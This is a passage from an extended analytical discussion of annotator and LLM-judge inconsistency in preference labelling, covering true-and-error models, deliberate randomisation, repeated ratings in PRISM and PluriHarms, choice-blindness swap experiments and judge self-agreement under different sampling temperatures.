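Equal counts of the two kinds of reversal don't prove that no one's preference changed. If a tenth of people switched from A to B and another tenth from B to A, each kind of reversal would occur 19.6 percent of the time. The model would attribute all the reversals to error and estimate e at 27 percent instead of 20.

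Researchers can avoid this by asking each question twice in every block, a short stretch of the experiment. *Individual true and error model*, a 2020 paper on fitting the model to limited data, explains that the second version often reverses the order of the options and that other questions usually come between the two. The model assumes that true preferences stay the same within a block but may change between blocks. In the example with changes in both directions, people would reverse their choices 32 percent of the time within a block and 39.2 percent of the time between blocks. Researchers can calculate the correct error rate from the first figure and attribute the extra 7.2 points to changes in true preferences.

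### Using the model to test a theory

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, applied the model to restricted branch independence, a rule that some theories of choice imply and others contradict. Suppose two gambles both include a one-in-three chance of winning $10. According to the rule, raising that prize to $50 in both gambles should not change which one a person prefers.

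Someone who chooses differently after the change may be breaking the rule, or may have made a mistake in one of the two answers. With an error rate of 20 percent on each question, a person who always followed the rule would appear to break it 32 percent of the time. The researchers therefore need to know how often people change their answers to identical questions before interpreting different answers to related ones.

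Camerer used his retest in a similar way when he checked whether people violated expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. He allowed for 13.3 percent conflicting answers as ordinary inconsistency when questions were next to each other, and 24.1 percent when they were up to three places apart.

### What the model takes for granted

The estimate of e depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Camerer's students had a 13.3 percent flip rate on neighbouring repeats, which implies an error rate of about 7 percent, but a 35 percent flip rate on distant repeats, which implies about 23 percent. The threefold difference between these estimates may reflect memory more than how often people make mistakes.

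Someone can also misread a gamble the same way both times and give the same wrong answer twice, which the model counts as a true preference. In chatbot labelling, an annotator who misses the same factual mistake twice would look reliable.

The true-and-error model also has no separate category for people who are torn between two gambles. It treats their reversals as errors, as Gordon and colleagues' correction for self-disagreement does. When the two occasions are alike, reversals would split evenly between the two directions whatever their cause, so equal counts can't confirm the true-and-error explanation.

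When researchers pool answers from many people, they also need assumptions about how those people differ. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six restrictions that researchers place on choice probabilities. Two held up, but none of the restrictions on how people differ did. Assuming a single error rate for a whole group of annotators would be similarly risky.

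The most prominent dispute about independence is over whether people's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Birnbaum contrasts his model with the random preference model of Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in which people draw a new preference order at random for each choice. If the draws are independent, a person's cautious choice on one question doesn't help predict whether their next choice will be cautious. In Birnbaum's model, a true preference lasts for a whole block, so a cautious person should tend to choose safer gambles throughout it.

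To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need to check whether answers to different questions change together, because both accounts can produce the same flip rate on a single repeated question.

Cha and colleagues challenged Birnbaum's evidence that people's preferences had changed during an experiment. Birnbaum replied that they had examined a version of the true-and-error model that allowed only one pattern of true preferences. His own version allows a person's pattern to change between blocks, and such changes would violate the independence that his opponents assume.

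### People who vary on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva found evidence of another cause of reversals. In a later part of their experiment, they asked the same 80 students seven of the questions again, three times in a row, after telling them the questions would repeat. The students could hardly have forgotten their answers in so short a time, and they had no new information, yet 71 percent gave different answers to at least one question.

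On the hard questions, the flip rate was about 27 percent, only slightly lower than when the repeats were far apart. Students spent a median of two seconds on the second and third answers, so they probably weren't working the problem out again.

In the first part of the experiment, each question appeared once more with a third option, a simulated coin toss between the two gambles that cost one token, or 5 cents. Twenty-nine percent of students chose the coin toss at least once, mostly on the hard questions.

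At the end, the researchers asked why students had varied their answers to consecutive questions. Two assistants who did not know the study's purpose classified the explanations, and they agreed on the classification for 52 of the students who had varied. Of these, 41 said they had varied their answers deliberately, six said they had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and none called it a mistake. Most of those who varied deliberately mentioned spreading their risk or differences in risk between the gambles.

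This is deliberate randomisation. The researchers paid out on only one randomly selected choice from the parts with repeated questions. If the draw fell on a question that a student had answered A twice and B once, the student had in effect chosen a two-thirds chance of playing A and a one-third chance of playing B. Expected utility theory gives no reason to do this. The value of the mixture is

(2/3)V(A) + (1/3)V(B)

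which can't be higher than the value of the better gamble. Paying for a coin toss makes even less sense under the theory.

Mixing can make sense for someone who is unsure how to value the gambles and wants to avoid a bad result. Suppose a student has two ways of valuing money in mind. By the first, gamble A is worth $6 and B is worth $4, and by the second, these values are reversed. If the student judges each option by its worst valuation, both gambles are worth $4. But a coin toss between them is worth between $4 and $6 by either valuation, so the student prefers it to both. The student may therefore answer A on one occasion and B on the next without any change in attitude.

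Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random preference model could also fit the results if people drew a new ranking even between consecutive identical questions. That would not explain why people paid for the coin, but only a minority did. Announcing the repeats may also have encouraged students to vary their answers, since they may have wondered why they were asked the same thing three times. Camerer did not announce his repeats and found far fewer reversals when the repeats were consecutive, though he had only 30 such cases and used different gambles.

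The coin option might also have given students the idea of mixing. To check this and other concerns, the researchers gave 26 other students one hard question three times in a row, without a coin and with prizes of up to $45, and half of them varied their answers. Students also varied in two further experiments that did not involve gambles. When choosing between payments at different dates, 34 percent of 47 students did so, as did 42 percent of 57 when dividing money among themselves and two others.

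Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent variation and found that neither task difficulty nor mental effort could explain it. People's choices varied more when prominent features of the gambles conflicted, such as the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes. The two messages to the landlord present a similar conflict between courtesy and a better chance of getting the boiler fixed.

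Deliberate randomisation would affect how developers should combine repeated labels. An annotator who expects users to be divided might choose a courteous message over a firm one the first time and reverse the choice the next, to represent both groups. Neither label would be an error, and the annotator would not have changed their mind. Averaging the labels would preserve that mixture, while a majority vote would lose it. But annotators usually aren't affected by the response they choose, so they have less reason to spread their risk than someone playing for money.

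### Practice made choices more consistent, not better

Spicer and colleagues tested whether the preceding gambles cause reversals, since a £3 prize may seem large after a series of small ones and disappointing after larger ones. They showed each person 50 pairs of gambles in four rounds, with the first and third rounds in one order and the second and fourth in another. If the preceding gambles caused many of the reversals, people should have been more consistent between rounds with the same order. The order made no difference, and the same was true in a second experiment.

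People were more consistent when the average payoffs of two gambles were further apart. This seems to conflict with the weak effect of value in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment. However, they point out that gambles with similar payoffs also tend to be harder to compare, and that most experiments do not separate these two factors.

Consistency was also lower between rounds that were further apart. Either fading memory or a gradual change in preferences would produce this pattern. Each pair appeared only once per round, so flips within a round cannot be compared with flips across rounds to tell these explanations apart.

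People reversed their choices most often between the first round and later rounds, and they became more consistent with experience. Their choices increasingly followed simple rules, and moved no closer to the gamble with the higher average payoff or to the best choice under expected utility theory. So people may not have become more consistent for the reason assumed in true-and-error models, which is that practice reduces errors and lets people express their true preferences.

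Some participants in the kidney-allocation task similarly came to rely on fewer facts over time. If annotators also take shortcuts during a long labelling job, their self-agreement could rise while their labels become a worse guide to which response they would want.

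## Identical chatbot exchanges rated more than once in the PRISM dataset

Some chatbot datasets contain accidental retests, where a person scored the same response more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for such repeats in PRISM and found some with very different scores. They argue that in many of these cases the person had no preference to record.

### How participants scored responses

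In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people talk with chatbots about topics of their choice, including controversial ones. Participants opened each conversation with a message and saw up to four responses, each from a different model. They scored every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation. It wrote two responses in each later turn, and participants scored both.

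PRISM participants scored responses individually, whereas the ten chatbot users who repeated their judgments after three days chose between responses. Developers can turn the PRISM scores into preference labels by comparing responses within a turn. Kirk and colleagues wanted scores partly to show how strongly someone prefers a response. They acknowledge that scoring is more demanding than choosing and makes each person's answers noisier.

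### The repeated exchanges

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 19.9 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points. The person had sent exactly the same message in 135 of these 136 pairs, but only 65 of the 135 also had the same response. The other 70 were not true repeats, because people were scoring different responses.

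The researchers then required the response to come from the same model, which left 44 pairs. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted the pairs into four categories.

| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
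| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement that a person who leads an insurrection isn't good | 63 and 85 |

They reason that no preference about a greeting could justify scores of 10, 50 and 100, so these scores must come from someone with no attitude at all. The neutral answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, and its score may depend on which the person noticed. A score of 47 for a response that merely repeats the question suggests the person hadn't read it.

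These percentages describe only pairs that the researchers selected for inconsistency. As the researchers acknowledge, the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The researchers also don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases don't provide a rate of inconsistency.

The search also favoured trivial exchanges, because a chatbot often answers "Hello" in the same words but rarely writes the same long answer twice. Eighteen of the 44 pairs involved greetings, thanks and similar formulas, and the researchers classified all of these as non-attitudes. The share of non-attitudes might have been much lower if substantial answers had been repeated as often.

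An appendix reports a far higher rate of inconsistency, 55 percent of 43,933 pairs, reportedly at the same similarity threshold. The researchers don't explain why there are 64 times as many pairs as in the main analysis, but they probably matched only the users' messages. Every turn in PRISM contains several responses to one message, so the rate would mostly measure how often people liked one response better than another.

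### Sorting by content

The researchers sorted the 44 pairs by reading each exchange and judging it on five points, including the type of content, the quality of the response and whether a participant could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They combined these judgments without a fixed rule. They did not interview the participants or otherwise measure their attitudes.

The researchers point out that the type of content strongly predicted the category. All 18 generic exchanges and seven of the eight factual ones were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based exchanges were. They take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but the pattern largely follows from their sorting criteria, which treated generic or factual content as a typical sign of a non-attitude.

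In their scheme, low consistency over time indicates a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording indicates a constructed preference. Exact repeats keep the wording the same, so they can't show sensitivity to it. Under the same scheme, someone who constructs a preference may also judge differently on another day, in which case both categories would produce the same unstable scores.

Annotators could each give the same answer every time and still be measuring different things. In the researchers' example, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

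### Why identical responses might receive different scores

For some of the 44 repeats, the participant may have scored both copies in the same turn rather than at separate times. After the opening turn, participants saw two responses from the same model together. If the model wrote the same text twice, the pair would meet every criterion for an exact repeat.

Several of the published examples look like this. One person wrote, "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", and gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply about investing. This person is unlikely to have sent the same thanks in two conversations and received the same reply from the same model both times. The remark about insurrections begins with "I disagree", so it also seems to come from the middle of a conversation. The "Hello" scores must span at least two turns, because no turn shows more than two responses from one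 model.

Some of the differences may come from participants not moving the rating slider. Kirk and colleagues found an unusually large number of scores at exactly 50, which they attribute to participants leaving the slider where it started. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a score of 50. A participant who saw two identical responses in the same turn might have scored one and left the other at 50. The dataset records the turn in which each score was given, so researchers could check how many of the 44 pairs came from a single turn.

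When an exchange is repeated in different opening turns, whether a change in its score counts as a flip depends on the other responses in each turn. Suppose a participant scores the neutral answer about Kanye West at 87 beside three refusals at 30, and later at 54 beside three confused answers at 20. The score falls by 33 points, but the neutral answer is the best response both times, so a developer who compares responses within each turn would get the same preference labels. Because a large change in score is not necessarily a flip, the 19.9 percent is not comparable with the flip rates from choices between two responses.

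The earlier conversation may also affect the ratings. The researchers matched the user's message and the chatbot's response, but not what came before them. A response that suits the start of a conversation, such as "Hi there! How can I help you today?", would be a poor one later on.

### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The paper's other main dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful answer would be. Each person saw each request once. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged that, in three of the pairs, both requests asked for the same thing in different words. When the same person rated both requests in one of these three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time.

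| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret large differences like this as signs of constructed preferences that depend on surface wording.

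A single researcher judged the requests to be equivalent, and that judgment is debatable. One of the requests about apps specifies that the weaknesses should not be exploited, while the other asks for detailed steps, which people could reasonably see as more harmful. Li and colleagues also had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and kept no more than two, so two similar requests may be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm.

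We also lack a baseline for ordinary inconsistency like the one Camerer had for gambles. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so we can't tell how much of the 16.7 percent would occur even with identical wording.

For the other four pairs, the researchers decided which request was more harmful. In 7.9 percent of cases, people rated the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. This is harder to explain as a reasonable reaction to the different wording, but the researchers accept that the person may have misunderstood the scale.

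### Dropping the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that excluding inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms requests. The appendix suggests a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3 percent. The 18.6 percent figure probably comes from adding the 11 requests whose verdict changed when the researchers used only the less consistent half, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7 percent.

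"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning here. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. An annotator who gives 10 to a question about privacy law and 90 to a request for help with stalking will look inconsistent, even if they would repeat both ratings exactly.

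The less consistent half gave ratings that were 13 points lower on average. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign that unstable judgments are more permissive. But the gap could also arise if some people save high ratings for the worst requests in each theme, which would lower their averages and increase the variation in their ratings within themes.

Some verdicts would probably change whichever half of the annotators the researchers dropped, because each verdict was the majority vote of five annotators and Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline requests. The paper doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would show how many changes to expect.

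### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistent ratings don't simply reflect inattention, because PluriHarms excluded eight people who had failed attention checks and the rest easily recognised clear cases. On average, they rated clearly harmful requests 92 and clearly benign ones 7. Attention checks are better at finding people who are careless throughout than at detecting occasional lapses, but the differences between the three pairs support the researchers' argument.

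Suppose a lapse produces a random rating. For the Goldman Sachs requests, which most people rated close to zero, about two thirds of random ratings would be more than 30 points off. Large differences occurred in 5 percent of cases, so at most about 4 percent of ratings could be lapses. At that rate, lapses would produce large differences in only 3 to 4 percent of cases for the other two pairs, but the actual figures were 22 and 24 percent. Most of those differences need another explanation, such as uncertainty about technical requests or a real difference in what the two requests in a pair ask for.

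The argument against inattention as an explanation is weaker for PRISM. The researchers argue that inattention would not produce different categories for different types of content. But they derived the categories from their own reading of that content, and they attribute some of the measurement artefacts to inattention.

Another objection is that developers could keep all the labels and model the noise better. The researchers are sympathetic, but say the model would have to include systematic effects as well as random ones. Random errors tend to cancel out when many people rate the same request, but the average ratings of the two reactor requests still differed by 15 points. If the wording caused that difference, collecting more ratings would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

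### An older dispute about survey answers

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what an unstable answer means. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to many policy questions changed a great deal. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers from 1956 matched those from 1960 about as well as they matched those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the match would have been weaker over the longer interval. Converse concluded that some people had a fixed opinion on this question and the rest gave more or less random answers, which he called non-attitudes.

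Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He assumed that everyone had an underlying opinion and that each answer contained some random error. After correcting for the error, he found the underlying opinions were very stable. The amount of error had little to do with people's education or interest in politics, whereas non-attitudes should be more common among people who know little about politics. Achen mainly blamed vague questions for the error.

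As with the offence labels, the same answers could support both views. Suppose a question has two equally popular answers and 30 percent of people change theirs between interviews. This could be because 40 percent of people have fixed opinions and the other 60 percent answer at random, or because everyone has a fixed opinion but gives the wrong answer 18 percent of the time. Under both explanations, the rate would stay at 30 percent however long the interval was. A third interview wouldn't distinguish them either, because both predict that 55 percent of people will give the same answer all three times.

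*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers another explanation, that most people have conflicting thoughts about a political issue and answer according to whichever come to mind. Someone with two reasons to support a policy and one to oppose it, who thinks of one at random each time, would support it two thirds of the time and change their answer on 44 percent of repeats. This person has no single true answer, but the two-thirds figure still reflects their views.

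To test this, Zaller and Feldman used a survey that asked people what was on their minds as they answered policy questions. People often mentioned considerations on both sides, and those with more conflicting considerations gave less stable answers when interviewed again. The theory also explains why question wording and order affect answers, since both can bring different considerations to mind. Random error around a fixed opinion would not produce such shifts.

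Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, draw on evidence that includes 59 surveys. They note that about 25 percent of people typically change their answer when asked the same question again, and they reject the explanations that people lack preferences or that the questions are flawed.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Converse and on Zaller's later work, but do not discuss Achen's alternative. They found that age, education, politics and personality did little to predict which PluriHarms annotators were inconsistent, which resembles Achen's result. By his reasoning, this would suggest a problem with the task, but it is weak evidence because their measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated answers.

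PRISM contains some evidence of the kind that Zaller and Feldman used. After each conversation, participants rated how much qualities such as factuality and creativity had influenced their choice of model, and commented on the conversation as a whole. Where a repeat spans two conversations, researchers could check whether the participant gave different reasons each time. The 44 pairs were sorted without this information.

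## Annotators shown the response they had rejected as their own choice

Asking annotators for their reasons can help explain a flip, but only if they remember which response they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this by showing annotators the response they had rejected and asking why they had picked it. Most wrote a justification without objecting.

### A card trick with faces

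The method comes from an experiment on attractiveness. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per person, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

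People objected immediately on only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 percent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness. Some people gave reasons that could apply only to the face in the photo they were now holding. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, for example by praising a smile while looking at a solemn woman.

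### The same trick with chatbot responses

Wu tested language model judges and reward models, as well as 50 people recruited through Prolific. Each person judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, with responses of 50 to 500 characters, a paragraph at most. After ten of the choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page, told them they had selected it and asked them to justify the choice in writing. Four of these ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants could not look back at the pair.

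The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went unreported (95 percent interval 86 to 94). This interval assumes the swaps were independent, but the 18 objections came from 11 people. Allowing for repeat objections by the same person would widen it to about 85 to 97 percent at most.

Wu counted an objection only if a participant wrote that the response wasn't the one they had selected, so complaints about its quality didn't count. Another nine participants reported none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In total, 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the manipulation.

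| What the justification referred to | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The original choice | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response contained |
| The swapped-in response | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected response contained |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

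In one case, the prompt asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response explaining that Venus shines brightly in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about brightness.

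That example belongs to the smallest group of unreported swaps. In 62 percent of the 111 unreported swaps with a justification specific enough to trace, the justification fitted the original choice. Those participants may have noticed the swap and defended their real choice anyway, or written from memory without reading the page.

Language models sorted the justifications, with manual checks. A second round of review reclassified 13 justifications that the first round had matched to the swapped-in response. Two answers to the same question often share content, so some mistakes are likely. Wu could estimate how many by having the models also sort the 300 justifications from unswapped pages, without indicating which response each participant had seen.

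### Missing a swap and reversing a choice

An annotator can miss a swap and still make the same choice when asked again. Suppose she is comparing two messages to a landlord and prefers the polite one, but the next page shows the firm one as her choice. She might skim it and write that it asks for a repair date. If she later sees both messages side by side, she could still choose the polite one every time.

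Conversely, an annotator who is torn between the messages might remember which one she clicked and object to the swap immediately, then choose the other message on Thursday. No participant in Wu's experiment judged a pair twice, so the 91 percent figure does not directly measure the flip rate. Wu lists retest stability as future work.

The 91 percent figure is not an error rate for labels, because an ordinary labelling platform records the original click and doesn't replace it. Wu argues that people who notice a swap and stay silent corrupt the training data as much as people who miss it, but on such a platform neither group's labels would change.

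A wrong click is like an accidental swap because the platform records the response the annotator meant to reject as their choice. If annotators rarely object to swaps, a confirmation page that shows only the selected response would probably catch few wrong clicks. The confirmation window in the first kidney-allocation survey may therefore have been a weaker safeguard than it seemed, although a short list of patient facts is easier to check than a chatbot response.

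### Choosing again after a swap

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between 15 pairs of photographs of faces, rather than model responses. The participants explained six of their choices, but for three of these the researchers had swapped the photographs and showed them the rejected face as their choice. The participants then judged all the pairs again, with no swaps.

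Annotators repeated their original choice on 93.3 percent of the unswapped pairs they had explained and on 56.6 percent of the swapped ones, so the flip rates were 6.7 and 43.4 percent. The researchers assigned the swaps at random, so the swaps probably caused most of this difference.

When people hadn't noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice 43.8 percent of the time. This figure may exaggerate the effect of an unnoticed swap, because people are probably more likely to miss a swap when their preference is weak, and they would flip more often on those pairs even without a swap.

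In the first experiment, people rated both faces between their first and second choices, which may have strengthened the effect. In a second experiment without the ratings, 20 people repeated 83.3 percent of their unswapped choices and 61.6 percent of their swapped ones. The gap between the two rates was 22 points, down from 37 in the first experiment.

Holding the rejected photograph also gives people longer to look at it, which alone may make them like it more. To test this, the experimenter openly gave another 20 people either the chosen or the rejected photograph to look at for ten seconds. They repeated 88.3 percent of their choices after looking at the chosen face and 78.3 percent after looking at the rejected one. Johansson and colleagues conclude that extra exposure cannot explain the effect of a swap, but it could explain part of it. The gap was 12 points larger with swaps than with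 exposure alone, but a 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about −9 to 32.

Other studies found weaker or temporary effects. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who typed their reasons. About six minutes after choosing, people still rated the face they had chosen above the one they had rejected, but by less if the researchers had swapped the two faces. The average difference was 0.38 standard deviations for swapped pairs and 0.91 for unswapped pairs where people had also explained their choice. About two weeks later, among the 25 people who returned, the differences were 0.55 for swapped pairs and 0.58 for unswapped ones.

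In *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024), Remington, White and colleagues showed 50 people five swapped and five unswapped pairs of faces again at the end of a session. Swapping had no significant overall effect on the second choice, but they cite an earlier study in which swapped answers about politics had effects lasting up to a week.

A swap can probably shift a later choice between faces within the same session, but there is little evidence that the change lasts. This fits a constructed preference better than a changing one, because people seem to infer what they like from what they believe they chose.

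If wrong clicks have the same effect, they will also distort estimates of the error rate. Suppose an annotator prefers A but clicks B by mistake 10 percent of the time. With independent errors, she would flip on 18 percent of repeats. If a first mistake made her choose B again 43 percent of the time, as the swaps did in the first face experiment, her flip rate would fall to about 15 percent. The true-and-error model would then estimate her error rate at 8 percent instead of 10, since some of her mistakes would look like settled preferences.

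### Why people may not have objected

Participants who found the two responses about equally good had little reason to object. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported swaps less often when they were less confident in their choice. Wu doesn't report how strongly participants preferred the responses they chose. Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time, which could be because many pairs were close, or because participants read carelessly or used different standards.

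Weak preferences can't explain most of the missed swaps with faces. Someone with no preference flips half the time, so a flip rate of 6.7 percent on unswapped pairs means that people had no preference on at most 13 percent of them, yet they missed two thirds of the swaps. In the second experiment, they had no preference on at most a third of pairs and missed about three quarters of the swaps. People may have remembered some of their first choices, which would make these limits too low.

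Indifference could be more common with chatbot responses. The flip rate in the three-day retest was at most 32 percent, so people could have been evenly torn on up to 64 percent of pairs. If Wu's pairs were similar, weak preferences could account for many of the unreported swaps, but probably not all.

Forgetting is another possible explanation, because participants had to remember the wording of two responses they could no longer see. Many people remembered at least something about their original choice, since 69 justifications fitted it, but we can't tell how much the others remembered.

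People who did not notice that their chosen face had been swapped usually remembered both faces. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015) tested 37 students about 15 minutes after they had made their choices, in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*. After an unnoticed swap, the students recognised a face from the original pair 89 percent of the time, about as often as when there was no swap. But they correctly remembered whether they had chosen that face only 44 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for unswapped pairs. Some may have forgotten their choice before the swap, while others may have come to remember the swapped-in face as their choice.

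People may also trust the computer more than their own memory. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, interrupted a face-choice task with a fake Windows error, which an actor playing a researcher then fixed. When he seemed incompetent, 44 percent of participants reported the next swap, compared with 11 percent when he seemed competent. In an online version with 442 Prolific workers, a welcome message suggesting that the researchers were inexperienced made people more likely to report the first swap, but not later ones. People who read it also objected slightly more often when nothing had been swapped, so the message may have made them readier to complain as well as better at noticing swaps.

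Some people notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi and colleagues had 41 people choose between colour photographs, then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. The participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't reported and wrongly picked about 3 percent of the other pairs. A second group, who chose between faces, identified 20 of 68. In both experiments, people's pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they didn't report the swap.

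Of the ten people who never objected to a swapped photograph, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. A justification that fits the swapped-in response is therefore weak evidence that someone missed the swap. However, some participants may have worked out which pairs had been swapped only when they saw both pictures again.

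Wu rules out pressure to please the researcher, citing a study by Remington and colleagues in which autistic participants, who may be less susceptible to social pressure, missed swaps about as often as other participants. But both groups noticed so few swaps that the study could have missed a real difference, and its task used faces rather than model responses. The nine people in Wu's own experiment who described the manipulation only afterwards are more direct evidence, and they suggest that some participants did keep quiet. Wu recruited only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent, who might have been reluctant to dispute what a paying client told them.

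### Repeating the pairs from Wu's experiment

A better test would combine Wu's swaps with a second judgment. Annotators would choose between two responses and rate the strength of their preference. They would then justify the response shown on the next page, which for randomly selected pairs would be the one they had rejected. Later, they would judge every pair again, side by side and in a new order. The flip rate on unswapped pairs would be the baseline, and any increase on swapped pairs would measure the effect of the swap.

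The main comparison should include all swapped pairs, even those where the annotator noticed the swap, because dropping them would skew the sample toward weak preferences. Some control pages should show the rejected response and identify it as the one the annotator rejected, to measure the effect of rereading it. Researchers should wait until after the last judgment to ask whether any pages seemed suspicious, because asking earlier would make annotators wary.

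If swapped pairs produced no extra flips, the swaps annotators did not report would be evidence about their attention, memory or trust, but not about how stable their preferences are. If extra flips occurred only on pairs with a slight preference, that would suggest that near-indifferent annotators are easily swayed. If they also occurred on pairs with a strong preference, the researchers could repeat some pairs in the same session and others two weeks later to see whether the effect lasted.

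Comparing flip rates on swapped and unswapped pairs wouldn't need a much larger study. If annotators flipped on 25 percent of unswapped pairs and 40 percent of swapped ones, about 150 pairs of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The study would need somewhat more pairs if answers from the same person are correlated. Wu's participants justified 200 swapped and 300 unswapped choices. Repeating the unswapped pairs alone would have produced four times as many direct retests as the 75 from the ten chatbot users.

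## Language models judging the same pair more than once

Language models now supply many of the preference labels that people used to give for training and ranking other models. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Asking a judge about the same pair 50 times is cheap, and each new conversation starts with no record of earlier ones, so memory can't inflate self-agreement as it does with people.

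Researchers can repeat the question by sending exactly the same prompt again, swapping the order of the two responses, or asking a follow-up in the same conversation. The same model can look very stable by one method and unstable by another.

### Sending the same prompt again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested three models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with chatbot answers and human votes on them. Each model judged 761 pairs three times and could answer A, B or tie. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3 percent of pairs. On average, two of its runs therefore agreed on 61 to 74 percent of pairs, depending on how often all three verdicts differed. Some of the changes were to or from a tie.

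The paper measures consistency with Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), in a version that counts a change from A to B more heavily than a change from A to a tie. Alpha was 0.563 for Qwen3-32B, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B. Alpha between the human raters was 0.478, so even the most consistent model agreed with itself only slightly more than the raters agreed with one another.

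Much of this inconsistency comes from a setting. A language model calculates a score for every possible next word and then picks one partly at random. The temperature controls how much chance is involved. Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict, and its score for "A" is higher than its score for "B" by z. Ignoring ties, at temperature T,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−z/T)

This looks like the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the researcher chooses the temperature, T. If z is 1, the judge flips on 39 percent of repeats at a temperature of 1 and on 27 percent at 0.6. The flip rate approaches 0 as the temperature does. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, chance also affects the reasoning.

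Haldar and Hockenmaier used a temperature of 0.6. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) used 0 and suppressed most of the models' built-in reasoning. They repeated each judgment three to five times with 17 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alpha averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench. It was 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B, which is a quarter the size of Qwen3-32B, so the settings probably matter more here than model quality. Essay-scoring results in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also suggest this. Between 38 and 100 percent of the variance between a judge's repeated scores came from using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.

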